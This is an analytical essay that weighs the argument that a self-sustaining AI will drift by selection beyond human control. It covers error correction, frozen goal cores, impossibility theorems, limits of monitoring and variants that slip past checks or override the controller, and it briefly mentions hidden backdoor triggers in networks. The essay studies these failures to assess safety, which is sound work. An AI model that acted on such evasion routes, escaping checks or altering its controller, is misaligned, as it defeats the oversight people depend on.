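For a sequence that leaves ten times as many copies as its rivals, ln σ is about 2.3. Selection can then preserve a sequence of at most 230 letters if copying makes one mistake per 100 letters, or 230 million letters if it makes one per 100 million. Beyond this limit, called the error threshold, mistakes build up faster than selection removes them, and the population loses the sequence.

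The threshold gives the conditions under which a population loses inherited information. Even a trillion-bit program can avoid that loss if copying errors are corrected, so its length alone does not establish the case for substrate-needs convergence. If the program made one uncorrected copy of itself a day, *uL* would be a million, and no realistic advantage could preserve the program's information. With five copies and a majority vote, *uL* is 0.00001, and an advantage of 0.001 percent is enough. An engineered system would not need even that advantage, because it can delete faulty copies directly instead of waiting for them to lose a competition.

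The threshold also limits what evolution could do to a badly maintained system. If errors exceeded it, the system would lose the code for any new growth-oriented parts along with the code for its original goals. Cumulative evolution needs enough errors to produce new variants and enough accuracy to keep the successful ones. Error correction works against evolution by making new variants rare.

### Copying machines as well as files

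Some designers of self-replicating machines have treated evolution as a hazard to prevent. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) recommends machines that reproduce the same design in every generation and never mix their instructions with those of other machines.

One proposed safeguard uses a checksum as an activation key. If the checksum of a machine's instructions is wrong, the machine stops building, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. Designers can also keep the instructions outside the machines and broadcast them from a central source, so that the machines carry no copy that could mutate. Encrypting the instructions, as *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* describes, also helps because small changes then ruin the design.

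These measures protect the instructions but do not rule out inherited assembly faults like the one in Yudkowsky's example. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who warned that a badly built robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same fault.

How far such faults can accumulate depends on what the factory measures new parts against. Freitas and Merkle report Pavel Luksha's distinction between a copy's likeness to its parent and its likeness to the original ancestor. Suppose a factory compares each new robot arm with the arm that built it, and accepts any difference of up to a thousandth of a millimetre. If longer arms happened to build faster, the arms could become a tenth of a millimetre longer over 100 generations, even though every arm passed inspection. If the factory measured each arm against the original specification, no arm would be more than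 a thousandth of a millimetre out. The standard of length doesn't have to wear out either, because physicists define the metre by the speed of light.

A specification covers only the properties somebody thought to include. Differences in other properties, such as the electromagnetic effects in Thompson's chip, could still pass from machine to machine. A fixed replacement schedule, however, would stop most of these differences from affecting how many machines the factories built.

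Freitas and Merkle see two problems with their own advice. Hardware that can evolve would probably gain new abilities faster than centrally planned hardware, so people would be tempted to let it evolve. Replicators also become less safe as they learn from more varied sources, and a self-sustaining AI learns by definition.

### Variation that comes from learning

Linsefors and a commenter called chasmani discussed when natural selection could be kept out of an AI. Chasmani first argued from coding theory that a system's error rate can be made arbitrarily low for any finite time, and that without variation there is no selection. Linsefors agreed that the error rate was the big question, but included in it the randomness from interacting with the outside world. This matters because a majority vote among copies can repair a damaged file but cannot correct a mistake that every copy has learned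 from the same misleading data.

Chasmani also described evolution as movement across a landscape in which height represents how well a design spreads. Selection climbs in small steps, so a safe design whose neighbours all spread less well would tend to stay where it was, unless a rare large jump carried it to the slope of another hill. Linsefors replied that the size of the jumps depends on the source of the variation. Genetic mutations seldom change an organism much, but a small change in an intelligent system's goals might change its behaviour a great deal.

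This is a good reply because a learning system can change many parts of its code at once and reach designs that no series of small errors would reach. The same ability would let the system return to a safe design if it noticed the problem.

Chasmani also suggested that faster processes inside the AI might overwhelm selection. Linsefors thought they probably would for a time, but perhaps not forever. By the end, chasmani accepted that convergence might eventually be inevitable, and both wanted someone to investigate whether people could slow it down enough to solve the problem in practice.

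### What counts as an error

Landry and Ellen's main objection is that error correction works only where a checker has a reference to compare things with. Landry treats alignment itself as a form of error correction, because any method of keeping an AI aligned has to detect and correct departures from some standard. Ellen argues that the standard becomes less clear at each higher level of the system. The table lists the levels, with an invented example for the last one.

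| Level | Example of an error | What a checker could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | A cosmic ray flips a bit | Redundant copies |
| Transmitted data | Interference garbles a message on a cable | A checksum sent with the message |
| Installed software | A malicious program gets in by posing as a harmless one | A list of known malicious code |
| A program's output | A sentence threatens to kill someone | A list of banned words, which misses the context |
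| Learned behaviour | A neural network misbehaves only after a rare trigger | A trusted earlier version, if there is one |
| An industrial system | Factories that all work as designed drain a river between them | Partial standards, such as a minimum water level |

*Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* gives the example of a threat. The words "kill Bill" might refer to a film, a vote against legislation, or the murder of a man called Bill. A checker cannot find the error in any single word because it depends on the context, and there are an enormous number of possible combinations of words and contexts.

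In a neural network, even someone who can inspect every parameter may not be able to detect the fault. Remmelt Ellen cites research showing that an attacker who controls the random numbers used to set up a network can plant a hidden trigger. Finding even one input on which the network behaves differently from an untampered one would take an impractical amount of computing.

This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to trust a newly trained network. It is much less serious for a system trying to keep an existing network unchanged, because comparing the current file with the stored original would immediately reveal any alteration. The hidden trigger is a reason to be careful about what gets frozen, but it does not show that freezing fails.

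The reply combines two tasks of very different difficulty. To keep a program from evolving, a checker has to detect whether the program has changed, which requires no standard of good behaviour. Keeping the program's effects safe is much harder, because the checker has to distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. Ellen's levels show why this second task is hard, but they don't make the first any harder. A network with trillions of parameters is still a file, and a checksum works on it as well as on a list of phone numbers.

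Even at the highest levels, a partial standard is possible. Nobody could write down the correct state of an industrial economy, but people could specify how much oxygen the air must contain or how warm the climate may become. Human extinction is easier to define than a threatening sentence, and such limits would cover some of the changes that could cause it, though not every danger.

Landry and Ellen are right, however, that a self-sustaining AI cannot reject every change, because it must keep learning. The remaining possibility is to freeze the parts that encode its goals and checks and let the rest change.

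### A frozen core

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote a report on whether AI could lock in values for very long periods, proposed something like this for self-copying space probes. In a passage that Remmelt Ellen quotes, Shulman imagines probes that colonise other galaxies as fast as possible and only then produce welfare. Each probe would carry an AI program, star maps and a library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in all. The instructions about its final purpose might add only a billionth to that total.

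A billionth of an exabyte is a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. At the error rate in the earlier example, keeping five copies of those instructions would leave about a 1.5 percent chance of even one error in 500 years. Seven copies would reduce the chance to about one in 20 million.

Shulman later explained that the purpose of error-correcting codes is to keep the same programs available for aeons to evaluate later changes. The codes would not prevent every change that comes from learning. Ellen replied that a probe flexible enough to learn could not also compare its new code with the original copies. That is true if the new code has to match the old, but an evaluator can test a design it has never seen, just as a court can test a new law against an old constitution.

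Landry questioned whether the instructions about welfare would survive until the probes needed them, and whether the probes could recognise when that time had come. Even if both happened, such a small set of instructions might not be able to redirect everything else. Landry compared this to one person trying to give orders to 100,000 people shouting in an auditorium.

Redundant copies resolve the worry about survival. The comparison with the auditorium is weaker than it sounds, because a piece of code's influence depends more on its position than on its size. A few lines that block unapproved software can control a very large machine if all software has to pass through them. But Shulman's instructions would have no such position while dormant, since nothing else would depend on them. A frozen core would be safer if the factories could build nothing without its approval, just as the secretion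 genes in Aevol were safer where they overlapped with genes the organism needed.

Ellen also objects that flexible probes might outcompete rigid ones. A single group could launch probes whose code was free to mutate, and these might multiply faster. But the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. A singleton would also face this competition only if it allowed rivals to appear.

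A commenter on *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* proposed the same division for a system on Earth. Redundancy would make a central controller immutable, with its intelligence inseparable from its goals. It would direct other systems that could change and adapt but could not maintain themselves independently. The controller could keep learning facts without changing its reasoning or purpose. The commenter asked whether anyone had a strong refutation.

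### How changing parts could redirect fixed ones

Ellen replies that the parts left free to change can alter what the frozen parts do. In Ellen's view, the goal a system pursues depends on both what its code specifies and how its hardware interacts with the world. *Toxoplasma*, for example, changes a rat's behavior without changing its genes.

Suppose a fixed rule shuts down any factory whose waste would make the local water undrinkable. To apply the rule, the system predicts the waste's effects using a chemical model that it updates as it learns. One version of the model slightly underestimates the harm. Factories that use this version shut down less often, so they build more machines, and they install the same version in them. After many rounds the permissive version is everywhere, and the rule no longer protects the water even though every bit of it is still correct.

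The designers could respond by freezing more of the system. They could add fixed sensors that test the water directly, or require every new model to predict a fixed set of past measurements correctly. They could also have one central office issue the same model to every factory, so that a permissive version would gain no advantage over its rivals. This would remove the selection even if the office could not tell which models were permissive, but the office might still choose a bad model for everyone.

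Each addition to the core makes the system less able to adapt. Sensors designed to detect 200 pollutants will miss a new one, and a system that cannot update its sensors becomes less suited to the world as the world changes. Ellen argues that programs that inspect a network's internal workings must also change, because they need new code to interpret the new layers of code the network develops. The commenter who proposed the immutable controller asked where the limit of this trade-off lies, and suggested that a system might get nearly all the useful flexibility while keeping enough redundancy to resist drift. Nobody has measured how much of a self-sustaining AI would have to remain changeable.

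A check can also fail without being corrupted, as Ofria's inspection of the Avida programs did until he changed the test. A core that nothing can alter would be safe from corruption, but if its test turned out to be wrong, nobody could change it as Ofria did.

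## Whether the effects of a self-sustaining AI are too many to control

Error correction might preserve a controller's code for centuries, but the controller would still have to keep up with what the rest of the AI does to the world. According to step 5 of Petillo's chain, no controller could do this. Petillo leaves the proof of this step to others in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, so the case for it comes mainly from Landry and Ellen, who combine an analysis of how control works with theorems from mathematics and computer science.

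### Five steps, each with gaps

In *The Control Problem*, Ellen describes control as a loop that the AI has to keep repeating. For example, if a factory releases a solvent into a river, sensors have to detect it. The AI then updates its model of the river, simulates where the solvent will go, compares the predicted concentration with a safe limit, and closes a valve or treats the water. Then the sensors have to check whether this worked.

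The table gives the limits that Ellen raises at each step, with invented examples from the river.

| Step | Limits on control | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noise, coarse instruments, data lost in compression | No sensor tests for the solvent |
| Model | The world is more complex than the machinery, which cannot know what code it will learn later | The model omits a bacterium that turns the solvent into a poison |
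| Simulate | Small errors grow, and some processes have no shortcut | The flood arrives before the forecast |
| Compare | Different kinds of effect are hard to weigh, and people disagree about values | The limit protects adults but not infants |
| Correct | Delay, and the short reach of local equipment | The solvent is already in the groundwater |

Ellen presents most of these limits as questions for researchers, and some matter much more than others. Ellen mentions the Planck limit, a length far smaller than a proton, but nothing on that scale determines whether, for example, water is safe to drink. Ellen also mentions the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case exactly, but known methods quickly get within 1 percent of the best answer. Delay is a more serious limit, because a correct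 prediction doesn't help if the harm spreads faster than the AI can respond.

Ellen also argues that the gaps multiply. If each of the five steps handled 90 percent of the effects that reached it, all five together would handle only about 59 percent. However, the loop repeats, so there are further chances to notice an effect that persists. If each pass independently caught 59 percent of whatever remained, only about one effect in 7,500 would escape ten passes. But the passes may not be independent, since a sensor that cannot detect the solvent will miss it every time.

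### Selection through everything, control through a little

Ellen's main claim is that selection can act on far more effects than control can. A control loop can respond only to effects that it can detect, model, simulate, evaluate and correct. Selection makes a part more common if any of its physical effects leads to more parts of the same kind, whether or not anything is tracking that effect.

According to the argument, greater intelligence widens the gap because it requires more components, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. A system with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs that might interact, and one with 2,000 has 1,999,000. But engineers usually keep most pairs from interacting by using walls, firewalls and standard connectors, so the number of actual interactions can grow roughly in proportion to the number of components. Heat and vibration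 still cross these barriers, although they usually weaken with distance.

The advocates have good reason to think that most effects escape control, but this does not establish that the lethal ones do, which is a bigger gap in the reasoning. Suppose an AI has a million kinds of effect and its controller can track only 1,000 of them. If 200 kinds could contribute to human extinction, the controller might be tracking all 200 or none of them. A random choice of 1,000 would probably miss all 200, but nobody would choose at random. For step 5 to lead to disaster, some effects must harm people, escape control, and help spread the parts that cause them.

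A thermostat can keep a room comfortable for years without tracking any of the roughly 25 billion trillion molecules in each litre of air. It measures one average and has two responses. Ellen quotes a definition of control that allows for this, from a survey of impossibility results by the computer scientists Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy. Under that definition, one system controls another if it can influence the other into a desired subset of its possible states. *Limits to Control*, which sets out the research field that the advocates hope to establish, uses the same definition but adds that controlling a fully autonomous AI requires tracking its effects internally. That requirement needs a separate argument because it isn't part of the definition.

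Ellen anticipates the thermostat objection and argues that temperature and pressure are misleading examples. Engineers know how to measure and adjust them, but in Ellen's view hardware would also need innumerable other conditions that no built-in method could control. A controller would therefore need something like a thermostat for every condition people depend on, including any that nobody has identified.

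Refrigerants show how hard it could be to notice all of an AI's effects. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe alternative to toxic refrigerants, and nobody was checking whether they let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. People could control this effect once they knew about it, but finding it took more than 40 years.

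### What impossibility theorems can and cannot establish

Yampolskiy has argued for years that nobody can fully control advanced AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives the example of someone ordering a perfectly obedient AI to disobey. If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. No AI can therefore obey every possible command, but an AI could fail to obey this one and still obey every command that matters for safety.

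In their survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility theorems by mechanism, such as deduction, trade-offs or the amount of computing a problem takes. They found that some theorems were too specific to apply widely, or relied on hidden assumptions. They also concluded that the deductive theorems rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. To establish uncontainability, the advocates would also have to rule out a guarantee that the risk is merely very low.

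Haider argues that complete control of AI is unattainable, and defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. This definition is so strict that people don't have complete control of even simple machines such as bicycles.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem that comes up most often in this debate was proved by Henry Rice in 1953. It concerns what programs do, not their length or the instructions they contain. Rice proved that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether that program has the property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) bases a general argument against verifying AI on this theorem in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

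To see why, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever open a certain valve. An engineer could take any program that cannot access the valve and write a second program that runs the first to the end and then opens the valve. The checker's result for the second program would then show whether the first ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

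Rice's theorem applies only to a checker that has to give a correct yes or no for every possible program. A checker that may answer "not proven" can establish that many programs are safe. A cautious AI could run only programs its checker had approved. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would not need them if the approved ones could do the work. Ellen has acknowledged in a comment under *The Control Problem* that Landry's published answers about Rice's theorem need more explanation.

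Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment, and so extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. The paper represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Rice's theorem also applies to the property "will still be safe after the next change", so no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be guaranteed to stay safe.

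But the rule for making changes could itself require a proof, as it does in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A similar machine could adopt a new version only after proving that the version is safe and will apply the same rule to its own successor. If the logic is sound, every later version will also be safe, even as the system keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita counts restrictions like this as sacrifices, because they give up some generality, speed or exactness. The theorem does not show how much a system would have to give up, which is a practical question.

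The paper also considers inspections with limited time or limited tests. Unless such an inspection rejects valid evidence, some sequence of versions passes it at every stage while persistently violating the safety requirement. This shows that the sequence exists, but not that a real system is likely to follow it.

Rice's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. In principle, a checker could go through every state of a particular machine, although this might take longer than the age of the universe. Gumbau Mezquita responds by citing Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. But that theorem covers finite structures of any size, and the Earth's supply of silicon is limited. For an AI confined to one planet, verification would be extremely hard but not impossible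 in the sense that Rice and Trakhtenbrot proved.

### Ashby's law and the good regulator

W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, worked out how many responses a regulator needs. The law of requisite variety, which Ashby published in 1956, is simplest when any fixed response would lead to a different outcome for each disturbance. In that case,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

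A controller that faces 100 disturbances with only 5 responses cannot narrow the results to fewer than 20 outcomes. This limit would support step 5 if the threats to human survival greatly outnumbered what the AI could do about them. But disturbances count separately only if they have different effects on whatever the controller is trying to protect. For a thermostat, all the arrangements of the air molecules in a room amount to two conditions, too cold and warm enough. Five responses might also be enough if people could live with any of the 20 outcomes.

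Ellen also mentions the good regulator theorem when discussing a world too complex for the machinery to model. Roger Conant and Ashby published it in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which suggests more than they proved. They proved that if a regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible and is no more complicated than it has to be, it always responds the same way to the same state of the system. They called this mapping from states to responses a model. A thermostat has a model in this sense because it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The theorem does not require a regulator to simulate the world in detail, and it does not limit how well a small system can model a larger one.

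### Chaos and irreducibility

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error of one millimetre doubles every hour, it exceeds 1,000 kilometres after 30 hours. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends useful prediction by only about ten hours.

A controller that uses feedback can keep the object in place indefinitely without predicting its long-term path. Suppose it measures the position every hour to within a millimetre and moves the object back to where it should be. The remaining error is at most one millimetre, and it can grow to only two before the next correction, so the controller never has to predict more than an hour ahead. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle, and experimenters soon did it with a vibrating metal ribbon.

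For systems with simple linear dynamics, the data-rate theorem gives the minimum amount of information such feedback needs. Controlling an error that doubles every hour takes just over one bit of feedback an hour. A million separate errors like this would take about 280 bits a second, less than a modem from the 1960s could carry. Errors that fade by themselves add nothing to the total, however many there are.

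This is the right comparison for step 5 because it compares the available control with the number of errors that grow, rather than the number of effects. It doesn't settle the matter in the critics' favour, though, because controlling each growing error still requires a sensor that can detect it and equipment that can influence it. Engineers know which errors grow in a metal ribbon, but nobody has a full list for an ecosystem.

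The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the related idea of computational irreducibility, which means that for some processes, no calculation can reach the result faster than the process itself. His best-known example, Rule 30, recolours a row of black and white cells in steps, with each cell's next colour determined by its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks random, and Wolfram has conjectured that there is no shortcut for finding the colour of the central cell at a given step.

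If Ellen is right that a self-sustaining AI's effects are irreducible, the AI could not simulate them in detail before they happened. But irreducible effects can still have firm limits. In Rule 30, the pattern spreads by at most one cell per step, so anyone can work out without running the program that after 1,000 steps every cell more than 1,000 places from the start will still be white. Safety often depends on this kind of limit, such as whether a poison can cross a barrier, and advocates would need to explain why a self-sustaining AI could not rely on such limits.

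### What a proof about software leaves out

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program will do, has traditionally taken so much expert work that few projects have attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the proof concerns one particular program.

When engineers can't prove that a program is safe, they can rewrite it until they can, and an AI could do the same with its own software. A self-sustaining AI that wrote its own proofs might therefore verify much of its code.

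But such proofs are narrow. Suppose an AI proves that the program running one of its furnaces can never crash from a memory error. The proof does not cover the heat the furnace gives off, the mine that supplied its metals, or the toxicity of its smoke.

Even inside a computer, a proof that ignores physical effects can fail to keep a system safe. In 2014, researchers reported that a program could flip bits in one part of a memory chip by reading neighbouring parts very rapidly, an effect known as Rowhammer. A proof that a program never writes to a protected part of memory could be valid and still fail to protect it, because the proof assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it. Ellen has this kind of effect in mind. However, once researchers had found Rowhammer, manufacturers could add defences to their chips, although attackers later got around some of them.

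### Who corrects the controller

The controller of a self-sustaining AI would be one of its parts and have side effects of its own, so it would need a controller too. Von Neumann's voting components avoid this regress for random faults, but they do not help if they all apply the same mistaken standard of safety. A defender of the argument, commenting on Petillo's post, wrote that adding layers of control does not solve the problem, because every layer has to rely on somebody's judgment about what is relevant.

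Gumbau Mezquita gives a formal version of the regress. A supervisor that can audit any general AI must itself be a general AI, so it needs a supervisor too. However many levels of supervisors there are, the highest one has no supervisor.

This reasoning assumes that the supervisor has to work everything out for itself. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku puzzle. A huge AI might need weeks to find a proof that a small, fixed program could check in seconds, and people could examine that program thoroughly before relying on it. The tower of supervisors would then end with a program simpler than the AI rather than a more powerful one.

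But a proof checker can establish only that the conclusions follow from the premises. If a proof assumes that a solvent breaks down in sunlight, somebody has to find out whether it does. Measurements can correct a false premise even when every supervisor believes it, but only if somebody thinks to take them. The regress is therefore less of a problem for checking logic than for deciding what to measure, because a higher supervisor might overlook the same measurement as the one below.

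Petillo adds that a full model of the consequences of an AI's actions would have to include the AI itself, because its actions change the world it then responds to. No system can hold a complete, up-to-date copy of itself and everything else. It can use a simplified model, as a company does when it accounts for its own effect on prices, but that model might omit something that later matters.

### Whether aircraft are a fair comparison

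The commenter who denied that errors have to accumulate had pointed to how reliably engineers run complicated systems. A defender of the argument replied that control fails where nobody thought to look, and gave Boeing as an example. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. Boeing and its regulator already had procedures to prevent such mistakes, and two fatal crashes of the same aircraft family had given them good reason to be careful. The defender imagined how the mistake could still have happened, with a worker distracted by a text message and an inspector having a bad morning.

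The Boeing incident is good evidence that careful organisations miss things, but not that these oversights accumulate. Everyone on the aircraft survived, the regulator grounded similar planes, and inspections found loose bolts on some of them. Flying has also become much safer since the 1970s, even though aircraft have become more complicated. If complexity always grew faster than the ability to control it, flying should have become more dangerous.

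Advocates reply that this success depends on limited scope. Ellen agrees that engineers can make very complicated systems reliable, and that backups work well in aeronautics, where the software does not keep changing. In most engineering, experience steadily reduces the unknowns, but a self-sustaining AI would keep learning and entering new situations, so new unknowns would keep appearing.

Petillo makes a related distinction between keeping a machine working as intended and controlling its effects on the rest of the world. Engineers have become very good at stopping jets from crashing but have put much less effort into managing how air travel changes society. The plough also had effects that its makers were not trying to control. It increased harvests, and the surpluses supported larger populations, ruling elites and wars, which in turn created demand for other inventions.

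This reply supports step 5 better than the borrowed theorems do. Our best examples of control come from machines with a narrow purpose, and nobody has kept all the effects of an industrial economy within chosen limits for centuries. However, the AI could partly choose how much it has to control. It would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories, but it could decline to introduce new chemicals or to expand beyond a certain size. One of Petillo's critics suggested that if an AI found its complexity growing faster than its control, it could stop improving itself or make itself simpler. Petillo had already given the advocates' answer to this kind of self-restraint, which is that someone else might build an unrestricted AI that would make the restrained one irrelevant. That is a serious worry about competition, but it doesn't apply to a system with no rivals, which might stay within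 what it could control.

Another critic gave the example of semiconductor factories, where people and automated systems notice and correct failures before they accumulate and kill everyone. Ellen replied that these factories depend on human workers, both on site and throughout their supply chains. A factory that harmed too many of its workers could not keep operating, so the economy limits the damage even where no engineer has thought about it. With a self-sustaining AI, this protection would disappear, and safety would depend entirely on deliberate control. Ellen is right that the protection would disappear. This makes deliberate control more important, but it does not show that such control would be insufficient.

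### The hashiness model

Anders Sandberg, the researcher who discussed error correction with Landry, has proposed a way to make the dispute mathematical, using an idea from cryptography. A hash function turns any message into a fixed-length string of bits, and changing one letter of the message changes about half of those bits in no predictable pattern. Finding a message whose hash begins with 20 zeros takes about a million tries, and finding one whose hash begins with 40 zeros takes about a trillion.

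Remmelt Ellen's *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024) quotes Sandberg's outline, in which mathematical functions that work on 0s and 1s represent the AI and the system meant to keep it aligned. The functions differ in circuit complexity (the number of basic logical operations needed to compute them) and in "hashiness" (how thoroughly they mix information). The aim is to find when the alignment system can no longer keep the AI's output within a desired set.

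Ellen considers every sequence of outputs that the machinery could produce. Some would eventually kill everyone and others would not. If the lethal and harmless sequences were as thoroughly mixed as the outputs of a hash function, a controller simpler than the AI would have to work out the consequences of each one to tell them apart. If they formed large separate regions, the controller could keep the AI's outputs well inside the harmless one.

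The proportion of safe outputs matters as much as the mixing. If half of all possible outputs were safe, a controller choosing at random would need two attempts on average to find one, however hashy the function was. If only one in a trillion were safe, the search could be hopeless. The controller would also have to test outputs in an accurate simulation, because nobody could undo a lethal attempt in the real world.

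The model's proofs are about functions, so applying them to AI requires showing how hashy the physical world is. There is reason to think that much of it is not very hashy. A self-sustaining AI has to keep furnaces hot, cleanrooms clean and spare parts arriving for centuries. If its actions had consequences as unpredictable as the output of a hash function, it would soon break down. The advocates' argument therefore works only if the world is regular enough for the AI to maintain its machines but too irregular for it to look after people. That is possible, because the two tasks depend on different conditions, but advocates would have to show it with a specific argument about human needs, because a general limit on control is not enough.

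### What has come of it

Landry and Sandberg needed five conversations to arrive at the model, and Ellen estimates that explaining uncontainability clearly to Sandberg took eight hours. In November 2024 Ellen invited mathematicians to join a project at AI Safety Camp that aimed to draft at least one paper by the following April. Ellen acknowledged in the invitation that nobody had yet written a theorem in mathematical notation that proved uncontainability from empirically sound premises. Ellen wrote that Landry had formalised the reasoning, but in a mixture of computer programs and "precise analytical language" that other researchers could not easily follow.

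The project ran from January to April 2025, with Sandberg leading the research and Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu on the team. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* summarises it as a "first, exploratory step" toward finding out which factors matter for control and how fast the resources needed for control grow. The summary leaves open whether those resources grow in proportion to the factors, exponentially or in sudden jumps. The answer is crucial for step 5, because a larger AI might be able to supply the resources if they grow only in proportion to its size, but almost certainly could not if they grow exponentially.

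Sandberg, Landry and Yampolskiy were among the researchers due to meet at the University of Louisville in June 2025 for the *Limits to Control Workshop*, according to its announcement. The host, HΩ, included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron in the reading list on its page, *Limits to Control Workshop*. No formal proof of step 5 seems to have been published since. Even a proof of uncontainability would cover only the weaker of Ellen's two conclusions, since the 2024 invitation left convergence on human extinction for later work.

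The people working on the model, who include Sandberg, may not all expect control to fail. A Future of Life Institute podcast episode with Sandberg opens with the more hopeful suggestion that, once AI is reliable enough, redundant systems could make it enormously more reliable.

### The dispute over the word "proof"

One of Petillo's readers asked for a link to the proof of step 5. Ellen warned that the answer would be unsatisfying, and asked whether the reader would recognise a proof written in an unfamiliar analytical language. Ellen also asked for patience, saying that conversations usually fail when people spend less than a fifth as much time understanding the argument as Ellen spends explaining it.

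Other critics find this approach a warning sign. One looked at Landry's 517-page book *An Immanent Metaphysics* and objected that it uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in nonstandard senses. The critic could not make sense of a shorter version, and argued that anyone who wants to establish a scientific claim has to communicate it in a clear and standard way, because otherwise they can dismiss every objection as a misunderstanding. The critic expected any paper co-written with Sandberg to be respectable, but predicted that it would prove something like Rice's theorem, under assumptions too strong for the result to reveal much about real AI.

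Ellen accepted part of the criticism. The advocates had stopped using the word "proof" and now wrote of "formal reasoning", because readers took "proof" to mean a mathematical one. Ellen had never claimed that a mathematical proof existed, and agreed that it would be a red flag if Landry insisted that people learn a whole new philosophy before checking the reasoning. Ellen thought the reasoning needed to be translated into terms that alignment researchers already accept, but that too few people were willing and able to help. Ellen also pointed out that engineers and analytic philosophers make formal arguments without ordinary mathematical notation.

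That is true, but those arguments follow published rules that other people can apply. Ellen compares the difficulty to the one Kurt Gödel faced when he had to invent new methods to prove the incompleteness theorems. But Gödel wrote for logicians in a notation close to one they already used, and John von Neumann understood the significance of the first theorem almost as soon as Gödel announced it. An unfamiliar idea can take time to learn, but readers have no reason to accept step 5 as proved until somebody writes down the proof.

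Translating the premises and conclusion into a standard formal language would also let software check every logical step. People would still have to judge whether the premises describe the real world, and in particular whether the effects that endanger humans are among those the AI cannot control.

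## Whether a superintelligence could police its own parts and keep its goals

An AI might not need to control everything it does to the world if it could stop harmful variants from spreading among its own parts. Most critics of substrate-needs convergence expect a competent superintelligence to manage this. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* wrote that the argument seems to work only if the superintelligence is incompetent, in that it devotes too little of its processing to finding and correcting these variants. Petillo agreed that it would not be competent enough, but replied that devoting more processing to the task would not help because the task is impossible.

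A commenter on *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* took selection seriously but expected the AI's foresight to prevent it. The commenter thought that, within a few thousand generations, cultures that value reproduction above everything else would come to dominate human societies with today's technology. But they expected the AI to be so good at minimising errors that selection might have no measurable effect before the sun explodes.

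### How many variants it has to catch

Suppose a variant has a fitness advantage of *s*, and in each replacement cycle the system finds and removes a fraction *c* of the machines that carry it. While the variant is rare, its share of the population multiplies in each cycle by about

(1 − *c*)(1 + *s*).

The variant spreads only if this number is greater than 1, which means that

*c* < *s* / (1 + *s*).

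For an advantage of 3 percent, the threshold is 0.03 ÷ 1.03, or about 2.9 percent. A system that catches only 5 percent of the copies in each cycle will therefore eliminate the variant. A single copy will start a line that averages about 46 machines in total before dying out. If the system catches half the copies, the average is about two.

| Fitness advantage | Share the system must catch in each cycle |
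|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 3% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 100% (twice as many copies) | 50% |
| 900% (ten times as many copies) | 90% |

These numbers favour the critics. One of them suggested that AIs could develop a culture of restraint, much as India's Hindu majority has never accepted eating cattle. Ellen replied that virtually all the machines would have to show such restraint, or humans would still die out. That requirement is much too strict if a variant does harm only once it is common.

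Ellen would be right about a variant so dangerous that a few copies could be lethal, because policing keeps a variant rare but doesn't eliminate it. If 1,000 machines out of a billion acquire the variant in each cycle, and the system catches half of all carriers per cycle, about 2,000 carriers will exist at any time.

The threshold also depends on how often the system checks. If a piece of software gains 3 percent each time it copies itself, and copies itself 100 times between checks, its share grows about 19-fold, so each check has to catch about 95 percent of the copies. False alarms also raise the threshold slightly, because removing ordinary machines makes the variant's losses smaller by comparison. If the checks mistakenly remove 1 percent of ordinary machines in each cycle, the threshold for a 3 percent advantage rises from 2.9 to 3.9 percent.

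### Variants that the checks miss

The advocates answer that *c* differs between variants, and that checking favours variants whose *c* is zero. Suppose one variant has a 5 percent advantage and the system catches half its copies, while another has a 1 percent advantage and the system never catches it. The first would outgrow the second without checks, but with them it disappears and the second grows by 1 percent a cycle. If the second starts as one machine in a million, it makes up half the population after about 1,400 cycles.

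Ellen argues that evolution would tend to produce variants with harmful functions that built-in checks cannot find. Engineers can keep human hackers out of a system, but these variants would come from the AI's own changing code. In a follow-up post, *Lenses of Control*, Petillo describes successive waves of variants that the controller has to "continuously suppress without fail". The most important are those that can override the controller or change its goals.

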